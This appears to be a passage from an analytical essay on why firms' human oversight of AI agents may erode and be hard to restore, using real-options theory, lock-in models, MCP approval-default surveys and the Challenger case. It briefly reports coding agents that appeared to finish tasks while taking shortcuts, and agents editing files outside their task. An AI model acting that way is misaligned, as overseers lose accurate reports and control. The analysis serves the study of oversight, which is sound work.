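Reviewers also get poorer feedback than people who do the work. A programmer whose code crashes learns about the mistake quickly, but a reviewer who approves a faulty change may never hear of it, particularly if the fault surfaces months later in another team's system. Singh and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by de Véricourt and Gürkan (2026), in which the way people verify a machine's output can keep them from learning whether it outperforms their own judgement. Such a reviewer could lose skill, or trust the AI too little, without any sign of it.

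Experienced reviewers eventually leave, so a firm's capacity also depends on training new ones. Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff, in which juniors become senior only by practising on work the AI doesn't cover, so they have less to practise on as the AI covers more. In the baseline, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it has fewer senior staff than it needs, and the loss is still only 1.5% of its tasks in 2035. These dates depend on an assumed adoption curve and are not a forecast. More generally, a firm that watched only its output would notice the problem years after it had stopped training replacements.

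Some labour data fit the first step of this account. Catrinescu cites US payroll figures from Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) on workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. By June 2026 their employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The figures don't measure review skill, and the OECD considers that language models have so far played a limited role in young people's difficulties in the job market. Still, if firms hire fewer young workers now, they will have fewer of their own staff to promote to senior reviewer a decade later.

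### Outputs, minutes and hours

Even highly skilled reviewers can check only so much. A firm can keep its level of review only if

number of outputs reviewed × time per review ≤ available reviewer hours.

Suppose a firm's agents produce 400 changes a week and a proper review takes 15 minutes. The firm needs 100 reviewer hours a week, or four people who each review for 25 hours. If the agents' output doubles and the staff stays the same, the firm must halve the time per review, leave half the changes unreviewed, or let a queue grow. Anthropic reports a smaller rise of 25% in pull requests among users of auto mode. With the same staff, that rise would cut the time per change from 15 minutes to 12.

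Such pressure is plausible at large software companies. Singh and colleagues report that AI generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, up from about half in late 2025, and that engineers approve it. That share does not measure how much code each engineer reviews, but engineers who once wrote most of the code now spend more of their time judging code they did not write.

Loss of skill reduces review capacity further, because less skilled reviewers need longer to reach the same standard. If a proper review takes 20 minutes instead of 15, the same 100 hours cover 300 changes instead of 400. If one of the four reviewers also leaves, the remaining 75 hours cover 225. The firm has then lost 44% of its review capacity but only a quarter of its reviewers, and the first visible sign is likely to be a queue of changes waiting for review.

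A cut in review time can be reversed if its only cause is a shortage of reviewers' hours. If agents produce fewer changes next year, the same reviewers can go back to spending 15 minutes on each. The cut is harder to reverse if hurried reviews also weaken the reviewers' skill, because they will then need more time than before to do the same work. Hiring can make up the shortfall only as fast as new reviewers learn the systems, and experienced reviewers have to spend some of their scarce hours teaching them.

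Evidence from the US patent office suggests that giving reviewers less time can weaken review even when they don't lose skill. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through promotions that reduced the time allotted to each application. After promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Fading skill is unlikely to explain this result, because the examiners were gaining experience throughout.

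## Sunk investment in automation

A firm that has handed work to AI agents may have paid to lay off its reviewers, connect the agents to its systems and reorganise other employees' work around them. These are sunk costs, meaning the firm can't recover the money by returning to human review. Sunk costs alone don't justify keeping the agents, but restoring review would require new spending, of which retraining reviewers is only a part, and the firm doesn't know whether agents will be better or worse in two years. According to the economics of investment, such a firm may stay at a low oversight level that it wouldn't choose if it were starting afresh.

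### Two thresholds without uncertainty

Suppose a firm pays 100 to remove its reviewers, mostly for severance and technical work, and would pay 300 to restore them, mostly for recruitment and training. The interest rate is 10%. The firm's yearly saving from working without reviewers is the cost of their wages and of delays from review, minus the extra losses from uncaught errors. This saving is negative when the errors cost more than the reviewers did.

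If the firm expects the saving to stay constant, it compares the saving with the interest on the cost of switching. It removes the reviewers when this would save more than 10 a year, and restores them only when it is losing more than 30 a year without them. Between those points, it keeps whichever arrangement it already has.

Inside that band, a firm's oversight level depends on its past conditions, an effect called hysteresis. For example, two firms might have the same costs. The first had a good year in which working without reviewers would save 15, so it removed them. The second never stood to save more than 5, so it kept them. If the agents' errors then get worse and both firms face a loss of 20 a year from working without reviewers, the first still has no reviewers and the second still has all of them.

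### Why a firm waits

A firm that can't foresee its savings has a further reason to hesitate. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that with most investments the firm can't recover the money but can wait to spend it until it knows more. Economists call such a choice a real option because it resembles a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy something later without having to. Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty*, gave the first detailed account of investment in these terms.

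Waiting has value because it lets the firm avoid paying to remove its reviewers when doing so would save nothing. Suppose removing them costs 100 and, from next year, will save either 24 a year or nothing, with equal chances. If the firm removes them today, the expected saving is 12 a year, which is worth 120, so the expected gain is 20. If it waits a year, it learns which case it is in and removes them only if the saving is 24. It then has a 50% chance of a gain worth 140 next year, which makes the expected gain about 64 in today's money. The firm should therefore wait, even though it would also expect to profit from removing the reviewers now.

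McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that for reasonable parameter values a firm should wait to invest in an irreversible project until its benefits are twice its cost.

### The band when savings keep changing

In practice the uncertainty continues beyond a year, because agents improve, tasks get harder and wages change. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, treats a firm outside a market as holding an option to enter and a firm inside it as holding an option to leave. Similarly, a firm with reviewers has the option to remove them, and a firm without reviewers has the option to add them.

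Suppose the yearly saving wanders at random with no trend in either direction, and that switching costs the same both ways. The firm removes its reviewers when the saving rises to a threshold h, and restores them when the loss reaches h. The threshold solves

h − tanh(kh)/k = rI, where k = √(2r)/s.

- I is the cost of one switch, here 100 in either direction.
- r is the interest rate, 0.1, so rI is 10, the threshold without uncertainty.
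- s is the annual volatility of the saving. At s = 10, the saving typically moves by about 10 over a year.
- k combines interest and volatility, and is about 0.045 here. It is smaller when the saving is more volatile, which makes waiting more valuable.
- tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that starts at 0 and levels off at 1.

The formula comes from the difference between the firm's value without reviewers and its value with them. When the saving is x a year, this difference is x/r − C sinh(kx), where sinh is the hyperbolic sine and C is a constant. The first term is what the saving would be worth if it never changed, and the second corrects for the firm's ability to switch later. At the threshold, the difference must equal I, so that the switch just pays for itself. Its slope in x must also be zero there, because otherwise the firm could do better by switching slightly earlier or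 later. These two conditions determine C and h.

With these numbers, h is about 29. The firm removes its reviewers only when doing so would save at least 29 a year, and restores them only when it is losing at least 29 a year without them, although 10 a year would cover the interest in either case. Relative to their size, low switching costs widen the band much more than high ones do.

| Cost of a switch, each way | Threshold without uncertainty | Threshold with volatility of 10 |
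|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 11.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 29.3 |

This agrees with Dixit's numerical results, in which hysteresis was significant even when sunk costs were small. It also fits a pattern that Dixit (1992) set out to explain in *Investment and Hysteresis*: firms often wait to invest until well after it would pay, and they stay in business through long periods of losses.

A firm that has just removed its reviewers at a saving of 29 has about a 6% chance of restoring them within ten years, because the saving first has to fall by 59. If the firm ignored the value of waiting and switched at 10 in both directions, the chance would be 53%. These figures assume the saving has no trend. Steady improvement in agents would make the firm less likely to restore its reviewers, and a run of serious failures would make it more likely.

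### Uncertainty delays cuts as well

The value of waiting also protects reviewers who are still in their jobs, which people often overlook when they use this theory to explain why automation persists. For example, a firm that would neither gain nor lose by removing its reviewers today has a 75% chance of removing them within ten years if it ignores the value of waiting, but a 35% chance if it takes that value into account.

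Uncertainty therefore produces hysteresis, but not a ratchet by itself. If cutting oversight costs as much as restoring it, oversight falls as slowly as it rises. A ratchet requires a difference between the two, such as restoring oversight costing more than cutting it.

With the original costs of 100 to remove reviewers and 300 to restore them, and the same volatility, the firm removes its reviewers when the saving reaches about 31 and restores them when the loss reaches about 51. Uncertainty adds 21 to each threshold, which triples the saving required to cut review, from 10 to 31, but raises the loss required to restore it by only about 70%. The thresholds remain unequal because restoring review costs more than removing it, and the part of the restoration cost that comes from lost skill grows the longer the firm goes without reviewers.

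### What the fear of being second does

A firm benefits from waiting to invest only if the opportunity will still be there later. *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a survey of the field, describes two simple ways to add competitors to models of this decision. In one, the firm expects competitors to arrive, so waiting has a regular cost. In the other, they might arrive at any time, so waiting risks a sudden drop in profit. Both lead the firm to invest earlier. In models where the first firm to act takes everything, competition between two identical firms can eliminate the value of waiting, so each invests as soon as investing is at all profitable.

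For oversight, the extreme case is a firm that has only one chance to remove its reviewers, because a rival will take the business if it hesitates. If switching again costs 100 each way and volatility is 10, the firm removes its reviewers for a saving of only 6 a year. This is less than the yearly interest of 10 on the switching cost, but the firm accepts it because it can restore review if the saving turns into a loss. It does so only when the loss reaches rI + 1/k, or about 32 a year. This is slightly more than the earlier 29, because a firm that restores review can't remove its reviewers a second time.

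| | Removes reviewers at a saving of | Restores them at a loss of |
|---|---|---|
| Can wait as long as it likes | 29 | 29 |
| Has one chance to remove them | 6 | 32 |

Before rivalry, the firm was as reluctant to cut oversight as to restore it. Rivalry removed its reason to hesitate before cutting but left the obstacle to restoring oversight in place. Cuts are now easier to make than to reverse, even though neither switching cost has changed.

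Cuts made in a hurry are also more likely to go wrong. The firm that removed its reviewers at a saving of 6 has about a 23% chance of restoring them within ten years, compared with 6% for the firm that waited for a saving of 29. Pre-emption (moving early to forestall a rival) should therefore lead to more cuts and more reversals, and leave some firms losing money for years, but not enough to justify restoring their reviewers.

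The fear of being second matters mainly where an early lead lasts, for instance because customers sign long contracts, since most firms can otherwise cut review next month as easily as this month. Competition can also speed up the return of human review if customers would reward the first firm to restore it. And rivals don't always rush. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes an earlier result in which two firms facing enough uncertainty both delay their move.

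Tan's own model is about two powers racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all human cognitive work. Suppose deployment costs 10 and has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the first to deploy wins a prize and the other gets nothing. If it isn't, both lose 100. The expected loss from disaster is 20 whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A player therefore deploys once the prize exceeds 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 37.5. At a prize of 20, leading is worth −14 and following is worth −20. Doubling the loss from disaster leaves the first threshold at 12.5 and raises the second to 62.5, which widens the range between them that Tan calls the "suicide region".

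The cancellation depends on the rival deploying anyway, with the same chance of disaster. If both firms held back, neither would lose anything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, firms that can observe and respond to each other can sometimes do this. The result applies poorly to everyday review, where one firm's failure rarely harms its rival. In Tan's example, a disaster that hurt only the first mover would raise its threshold from 12.5 back to 37.5. One of Tan's remedies, making the developer liable for the damage, relies on the same logic.

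### Three models of adopting AI

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies real options analysis to firms adopting AI while the technology improves quickly. A firm can deploy a system now, wait until the next period, or run a pilot, which costs a little and lets the firm learn how to use AI. Deployment earns money immediately but ties the firm to a design that benefits from only part of later progress. Greater uncertainty about progress makes waiting and piloting more valuable, because the firm can still decline to deploy if AI disappoints. It doesn't change the value of deploying now, which depends only on the average outcome.

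In one of Tewari's examples, AI's capability is expected to rise from 1 to 1.8. If the installed system would capture 20% of that improvement, a pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and deployment −0.098. If it would capture 80%, deployment is worth 0.358 and is the best choice. The formulas give a threshold of 48%, above which deployment is best. Tewari models competition as a fixed cost of delay, such as lost customers or data. If waiting and piloting each carry a cost of 0.1, the threshold falls to 35%, so the firm commits to a less adaptable system than it would without rivals.

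For oversight, Tewari's model suggests that rapid progress can give a company reason to keep its reviewers while it experiments. Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI, cites some supporting evidence from Gandhi and colleagues (2026), who found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI reduced investment after the launch of a popular AI assistant in late 2022. They interpret this as firms waiting for uncertainty to clear, but they measured investment, not the number of reviewers. The model also leaves out what happens after deployment. It has only two periods, so it can't show whether a firm that regrets its choice reverses it.

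*Optimal automation under overdispersed discrete risk* (Cha, Han and colleagues, 2026) models automated trading and clearing in finance over time. A firm adjusts its level of automation as markets move between calm and stress, and losses arrive in clusters. Each adjustment has a cost proportional to its size, so the firm leaves automation unchanged whenever a small change would bring less benefit than it costs. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, automation added during a crisis stays above the level that suits calm markets for at least one period after the crisis ends.

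The simulations give this result only modest support. One extra unit of automation in one period is associated with 0.466 extra units in the next. If that rate held, about a tenth of a temporary increase would remain after three simulated business days. The range in which firms left automation unchanged was about as wide as one step of the calculation grid. Firms starting from the same level also automated slightly less under stress than in calm conditions, so the simulations don't show the surge that is supposed to persist. The paper's stock market data show that large price movements cluster, but they provide little evidence on whether firms keep automation they adopted in a crisis.

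*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) has what sounds like the strongest conclusion of the three, a corollary called "Irreversibility of Automation". In the paper, a firm gives each task to a person or an AI system, whichever costs less after adding a charge for risk. If the AI's cost never rises and the person's cost stays fixed, the firm never goes back to the person once the AI becomes cheaper.

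This irreversibility involves no sunk investment, because the corollary assumes negligible switching costs. The firm stays with AI because AI remains cheaper. Suppose a person costs 50 per task and the AI's cost falls from 60 to 40. The firm switches once the AI's cost drops below 50. If an accident then raised the charge for risk, bringing the AI's cost to 55, the firm would switch back immediately. Banerjee and Singh list greater AI risk, new regulation and better-trained workers among the things that could bring people back. They also list switching costs, but those would normally keep the firm where it is. The corollary describes a decline driven by reliability or cost that lasts only as long as its cause, so it is not evidence for a ratchet.

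### Which costs are really sunk

The width of the band depends on what a firm has to pay to make a change, and that cost differs greatly from one change to another.

| Change | Cost of making it | Cost of restoring review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off approval prompts | Almost none | Almost none |
| Renting an AI model by usage | Little in advance | Little |
| Connecting agents to the firm's systems | Integration work | Little, if the agents stay |
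| Dismissing reviewers | Severance pay | Recruitment, training and lost knowledge of the firm |
| Redesigning work so that nobody waits for review | Planning and retraining | A second redesign |

Severance and integration costs are sunk once paid, and the firm doesn't have to pay them again to restore human review, so they discourage cutting review more than they discourage bringing it back. Integration work also keeps its value if the firm keeps its AI agents and adds human checks to them. Models that only let firms choose between people and AI leave out this option.

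The AI itself may be the part of automation that commits a firm least. Banerjee and Wang (2026) point out in *The Reverse Big Push* that the companies that train models bear the large fixed cost, while the firms that use them pay as they go and can stop when demand falls. A human team is a longer commitment because its wages continue when business is slow. On this view, a firm that has no reviewers and faces uncertain demand has reason to put off hiring them, even if it could drop its AI at no cost.

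Firms that keep some people on the work have less to rebuild if they later restore human oversight. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, because raising an AI system's accuracy from good to nearly perfect costs far more than making it good. In their model, calibrated to tasks that involve interpreting images, most of the labour that firms could profitably save came from partial automation. The remaining workers finish the work rather than check it, but they know the task and could help train reviewers. Li and colleagues also find that shared AI services spread development costs over many users, so each firm sinks less money and automation becomes worthwhile for many more tasks.

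Changes that are easy to reverse can also come well before those that are hard to reverse. A firm might turn off approval prompts in spring and then, the following winter, dismiss the people who used to answer them because they no longer seem to have enough to do. Until the dismissals, it can return to its old level of oversight by changing a setting.

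## Increasing returns and lock-in to low-oversight designs

A firm's own spending and the choices of other firms can both keep it at a low level of oversight. If most buyers choose agents that work without stopping for approval, developers have reason to focus on those agents. Eventually even a firm that prefers human checks may do better without them. This lock-in depends on increasing returns, meaning that a design becomes more valuable as more people use it.

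### How an early lead becomes permanent

The standard model comes from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). In this model, two technologies compete to replace an old one. Firms arrive in random order, and each permanently adopts whichever technology is worth more to it at that moment. Half of the firms naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other, but each adoption makes the chosen technology more valuable to firms that arrive later.

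Suppose the technologies are two agent designs. The checkpoint design stops for human approval before risky actions, and the unattended design doesn't. The values below follow an example in Puffert's *Path Dependence*.

| | Value of the checkpoint design | Value of the unattended design |
|---|---|---|
| To a cautious firm | 10, plus 0.1 for each firm already using it | 8, plus 0.1 for each firm already using it |
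| To a firm in a hurry | 8, plus 0.1 for each firm already using it | 10, plus 0.1 for each firm already using it |

A cautious firm gives up checkpoints once the unattended design leads by more than 20 adopters. If 60 firms use checkpoints and 80 use the unattended design, both designs are worth 16 to the cautious firm. After one more firm adopts the unattended design, every new firm chooses it and its lead keeps growing.

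Until one design leads by 21 adoptions, the lead changes like a running tally of coin tosses. Reaching that point takes 441 adoptions on average, and the two designs are equally likely to win. But if 55% of arriving firms are in a hurry, the unattended design wins about 98.5% of the time. A temporary shock can also cause lock-in. If a price war makes speed so valuable that 21 firms in a row choose the unattended design, cautious firms will keep choosing it after the price war ends, even though no firm has lost any reviewers.

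The subsidy needed to bring back human checkpoints grows with the unattended design's lead. A cautious firm would need just over 0.1 to choose checkpoints when the unattended design leads by 21, over 3 at a lead of 50, and over 8 at a lead of 100. An earlier version of the model, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), warns that small subsidies will not revive a technology that has lost and that large ones can drive out the winner.

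These results assume that neither design benefits when a firm adopts the other. If half of each gain also goes to the rival design, cautious firms switch only at a lead of 41, which takes 1,681 adoptions on average. If nine-tenths of each gain also goes to the rival, they switch only at a lead of 201, which takes about 40,000 adoptions. Low-oversight designs therefore lock in only if using unattended agents improves them more than it improves agents with checkpoints.

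### Shared protocols and frameworks

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a common way to connect agents to databases, files and other tools. Developers can write one connection that works with many agents, so the protocol becomes more useful as more agents adopt it. In July 2026 the project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software development kits (SDKs), the packages developers use to build on it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

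Each new MCP connection can serve an agent with human checkpoints as well as one without them, because the protocol supports both designs. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends that a person always be able to refuse an agent's use of a tool, but doesn't require developers to provide any particular way of doing so. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* also documents a built-in state for tasks waiting for a user's input.

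In practice, human approval is usually optional. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced what 41 popular open-source programs do by default when an agent calls an ordinary MCP tool.

| Default before the tool runs | Applications | SDKs |
|---|---|---|
| The program asks the user | 7 | 0 |
| The program decides from the tool's risk labels | 1 | 0 |
| An AI classifier decides | 1 | 0 |
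| No approval step | 16 | 16 |

Seven of the 16 SDKs have a dedicated approval option that developers can turn on, five have a general hook where developers can insert a check, and four have neither. A broader survey, *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026), found that 37.2% of 1,723 applications on GitHub had an approval step that blocks the agent.

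These figures describe code but don't show how firms use it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, reports that most production systems include points where a person can inspect or reject an action. Both findings can be true because a company that builds on an SDK can add the approval step that the SDK leaves out.

Approval can also be awkward to add. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* that the CrewAI framework failed to carry out half of 672 approved actions when it resumed after a pause. They fixed the problem by repairing the framework's code.

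One developer's choice depends on another's most clearly in an MCP connection, which links a server, the program that provides a tool, to a host, the application that runs the agent. A server can get confirmation from the user only if the host passes the request on. Of the 32 hosts without an approval step, 26 don't pass requests on by default. Yao and colleagues calculate that if every destructive tool required an answer through this channel, 79% of the combinations of tool and host would end in a refusal. A server developer who requires confirmation would therefore lose most hosts, and a host developer gains little by passing on requests that few servers send.

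This could keep both sides at low oversight, but host developers can raise oversight on their own, because a host that asks the user before forwarding a request works with every server. If all the applications asked for approval before running any tool not labeled as safe, the share of combinations in which a destructive tool runs without approval would fall from 61% to about 5%.

### Other ways an unattended design could gain

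**Developer familiarity** seems to help both high-oversight and low-oversight designs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches developers to let safe actions through, notify users of recoverable ones and wait for approval before irreversible ones. It also warns that users abandon agents that interrupt too often, and suggests considering automatic approval for kinds of action that users always accept. Developers who follow this advice will know how to build checkpoints, but may remove them one by one as users keep approving the same kinds of action.

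Benchmarks often measure what an agent can finish alone. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, reproduce a METR chart that ranks models by the length of tasks, mostly in software engineering, that they complete autonomously 80% of the time. An agent gets no credit on this measure for stopping to ask a good question. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes testing oversight directly, by how well people detect problems, intervene and recover, and how much time and mental effort this takes. If buyers choose agents by their scores on unattended work, developers have a reason to neglect human checkpoints, but the chart doesn't show that they have done so.

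Testing agents unattended can even help reviewers learn which failures to look for. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists let coding agents work alone and then examined their outputs and logs. The scientists found cases where an agent appeared to finish a task but had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data.

**Training** also favours agents that work without people. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in agents to training in which a program can check the result. Code suits this method well because a computer can run it to check whether it works. This advantage for unattended agents doesn't depend on how many firms use them, so it isn't an increasing return in Arthur's sense. Training would produce increasing returns only if developers trained new agents on records of customers' unattended work, and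 those records improved unattended agents more than records of approvals and refusals improved agents with checkpoints. The progress that Reid and colleagues describe doesn't establish either condition.

**Business processes timed to machine speed** could create a stronger form of lock-in. Suppose a supplier's agent holds each price for only 30 seconds because most customers' agents respond immediately. If a buyer's staff need ten minutes to approve an order, the price will expire before they finish. The supplier has less reason to wait as more customers respond immediately, and the buyer can't change this by adding an approval button to its own software.

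Reid and colleagues describe in general terms how firms can lose such control. A firm that runs every agent in a process can set the rules alone. When its agents deal with other organisations' agents, some controls depend on shared agreements, and on the open internet there may be nobody in charge. Reid and colleagues analyse possible failures, but they don't measure how often firms have given up human approval to keep pace with their partners.

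### Why harmful lock-in may be rare

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that markets usually escape inferior designs, because someone can make money by moving users to a better one. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis) separates three claims that people often confuse:

- An early choice has lasting effects but does no harm.
- An early choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this at the time.
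- An early choice leads to a worse outcome even though people knew of a better one and could have reached it.

Only the last of these is a market failure. Liebowitz and Margolis think it requires unusual conditions, because someone must recognize the better choice and still fail to profit from it.

In another of Arthur's examples, all firms have the same tastes. One design starts with a value of 10 and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while the other starts at 4 but gains 0.3. Every firm picks the first, although the second would be worth more after 30 adoptions. Now suppose a company owns the second design, which might be an agent with checkpoints whose review tools improve quickly with use. It could win over the first 20 firms with discounts worth 63 in total. It could then charge the next 80 firms up to 948 in total before any would prefer the other design. A company that foresaw this would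 have good reason to offer the discounts.

Video recorders offer a historical example. Sony began selling its Betamax in 1975 and had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. VHS recorders, which could record for longer, arrived in 1977 and outsold Betamax within months. Compatibility mattered to people who wanted to swap tapes, but Betamax's early lead did not keep it ahead.

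The argument applies well to approval steps, because developers can often add them by updating software. In July 2026, MCP's designers revised the protocol so that a server can ask a question without keeping a connection open. Supabase, a database company, said in the release announcement that this would let its tools ask for confirmation before deleting data, which had been hard to support. Other companies already sell related features. StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026) advertises risk labels that help an agent decide which actions need a person. But the protocol treats such labels only as hints, and in 39 of the 41 programs that Yao and colleagues examined, labeling a tool as destructive changed nothing.

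Large buyers can demand oversight too. Passi and Singh point out that organisations deploying agents help set the agents' limits through procurement, permissions and logging. Regulation can create demand where buyers would not. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that the EU's AI Act mandates effective human oversight, including the ability to intervene and override. This requirement applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers have good reason to build oversight features for a bank or hospital that has to meet such a requirement, and other customers may then get the same features at little extra cost.

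### Where the objection is weaker

Liebowitz and Margolis's argument depends on a company being able to collect part of what users gain from a better design. The company can't collect what outsiders gain when an agent causes fewer accidents, so buyers may be content with a design that is worse for society as a whole.

The argument also depends on somebody recognising the better design in time. Puffert replies that the well-known cases of lock-in typically involve imperfect foresight. Firms may learn the value of human checks only after a rare and serious failure. By then, their partners and suppliers may have built their processes around unattended agents.

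An approval step is only one part of oversight. The update that cuts unapproved destructive actions to about 5% would also prompt users about far more harmless actions. Among tools that looked destructive but were not, the share of combinations that trigger a prompt would rise from 33% to 83%. Users already approve nearly all the prompts they see, so a software update could restore the prompts without restoring the attention or skill that makes them useful.

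### What would show real lock-in

Buyers would be locked in to low oversight if they wanted more, were willing to pay for it, and still couldn't get it. One sign would be a large customer that offered to pay for agents with working checkpoints and found no supplier. Another would be firms that bought such agents but had to switch the checkpoints off because their partners' systems didn't allow time for them.

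The surveys of agent software don't show lock-in. Yao et al. and Majeed et al. read source code, which shows what programs do by default but not what customers asked for. Approval steps could be missing because of lock-in, but equally because customers dislike prompts or because developers leave the decision to whoever builds the final product. Four of the 16 SDKs have no approval option or hook, and a buyer unhappy with one of them can choose from the other 12.

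Supabase came closer to meeting the test, since it had wanted to offer confirmations for some time and the shared protocol made that difficult. But it was a supplier rather than a buyer, and the next revision of the protocol removed the obstacle.

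## Shifting norms about acceptable autonomy

Even when agents with approval steps are easy to buy, a firm will pay for them only while its managers think it needs those steps. After a few years without a serious accident, the managers may decide that it no longer does.

Firms A and B show how this could make a lapse last. Suppose the 8 that each earns per round at low review is an average. In most rounds a firm earns 11, but about once in 100 rounds an agent's error costs it 300. A firm has an 82% chance of going 20 rounds without such a loss. Managers who judge by those rounds will believe that low review earns 11 and full review only 10, so they won't restore full review even if doing so is free.

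### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in a joint of one of the booster rockets. NASA had known for years that these seals came back damaged, and Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, explains why the agency kept flying the shuttle.

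At first the engineers expected no damage to the O-rings. When a returning booster showed some, the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, because a second ring would seal the joint if the first failed. The shuttle flew again and came back safely. They then used the damage they had accepted as a precedent for judging the next flight. Vaughan considers the first acceptance the critical decision. Each later decision looked routine, and the people involved did not notice that, together, their decisions kept widening the range of acceptable damage.

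A rule about human review can likewise allow a large cut through small steps. A rule that lets a firm cut review hours by up to 10% each quarter allows a 57% cut in two years. Limiting the total cut to 20% of the original hours would stop the decline in the third quarter.

NASA's engineers had reasons for discounting each warning. Sometimes they found and fixed a cause, such as a piece of lint on a ring, and several flights without damage followed. The worst damage until then came in January 1985, after three nights of about 20°F in Florida, but the engineers had no proof that cold was responsible and did not expect such weather again. By the middle of 1985 the rings were eroding on every flight. This reassured the engineers, because a new procedure for positioning the rings made erosion more likely, as they had predicted.

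The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident blamed managers who had put the schedule first and broken safety rules. After researching the archives, Vaughan called it a "mistake, not misconduct". She found that NASA's managers had followed every rule for launch decisions. The engineers who opposed the launch the night before had themselves repeatedly recommended flying despite damage to the O-rings. Managers who believed a cold morning launch was unsafe could have waited for the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F.

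The rules even made it harder to argue for caution that night. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, did not want to launch below 53°F. But their charts included data suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F and had caused trouble at 75°F. NASA expected engineers to support every recommendation with quantitative proof, so its managers attacked the analysis, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection. Vaughan accepts that schedule pressure mattered. In her account, it affected everyone's judgement over several years, without anyone having to order a risky launch.

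Vaughan's "deviance" was a departure from the way the design was supposed to perform, and NASA accepted it openly in official reviews. Popular accounts, such as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, often use the phrase for departures from safety protocols. In a firm that uses AI agents, an engineer who skips a required review to meet a deadline is knowingly breaking a rule, and an audit of rule-breaking would catch it. But a team might also investigate an agent's edit to a file outside its task, find no damage, and add such edits to the list of things agents may do without asking. This lowers the firm's oversight level, but the audit would miss it because the team followed procedure.

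### Drift towards the boundary

Oversight can also weaken without any formal decision. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Rasmussen (1997) notes that people have some freedom in how they do their jobs and keep trying small variations, which he compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers push them to cut costs, and they look for ways to save themselves effort, so cheaper and easier methods tend to survive and work moves towards the boundary of safe performance.

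Rasmussen blames an aggressive, competitive environment for much of the cost pressure, but the pressure to save effort would exist even without rivals. Ending a price war would therefore remove only part of the pressure to reduce review.

Several layers of protection can hide the drift, because when one layer weakens, the others still stop most failures. If three independent checks each miss 10% of an agent's dangerous errors, together they let through 1 error in 1,000. If the people running each check become less careful because they rely on the other two, and each check now misses 30%, then 27 in 1,000 get through, which is 27 times as many. Rasmussen found this kind of interaction in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. People in separate parts of the shipping company had made decisions about passengers, schedules and docking that seemed reasonable to each of them but were dangerous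 together.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns this account into a computer simulation and reproduces the drift. This shows that the mechanism is coherent, but a simulation can't show how fast real firms drift or whether most do.

Staff turnover makes a lower standard easier to accept. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation in his field took the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measured decline from there, so it overlooked earlier losses. One of his examples was a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s was annoyed when bluefin tuna got caught in his mackerel nets in the waters between Denmark and Sweden.

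A team of reviewers could forget an earlier standard faster than that. If a fifth of the team leaves each year, only about a third of the people who worked under full review are still there five years after it ends. To the rest, the current level of review doesn't look like a lapse, because it is the only one they have known at that firm. Pauly was writing about how scientists judge fish stocks, so his argument suggests how a norm might slip in a firm but doesn't show that it has.

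### What a quiet record can tell a firm

A firm that cuts review and sees no accident has some evidence that its agents are safe, but usually less than it seems. Suppose one in 1,000 unreviewed batches of agent work causes serious harm. The table shows how often a firm would see no harm, and the level of risk that a harm-free run rules out with 95% confidence.

| Unreviewed batches | Chance of no harm if the risk is 1 in 1,000 | A quiet run rules out risks above about |
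|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 3% |
| 300 | 74% | 1% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% |

If an agent causes serious harm once in every 1,000 batches on average, 61% of firms using it would see no serious harm in their first 500 batches. NASA had even less evidence before the Challenger disaster. The 24 earlier shuttle flights all returned safely, which ruled out only a risk of loss above about 12% per flight. The programme eventually lost 2 of its 135 flights, and at that rate, a run of 24 safe flights had a 70% chance.

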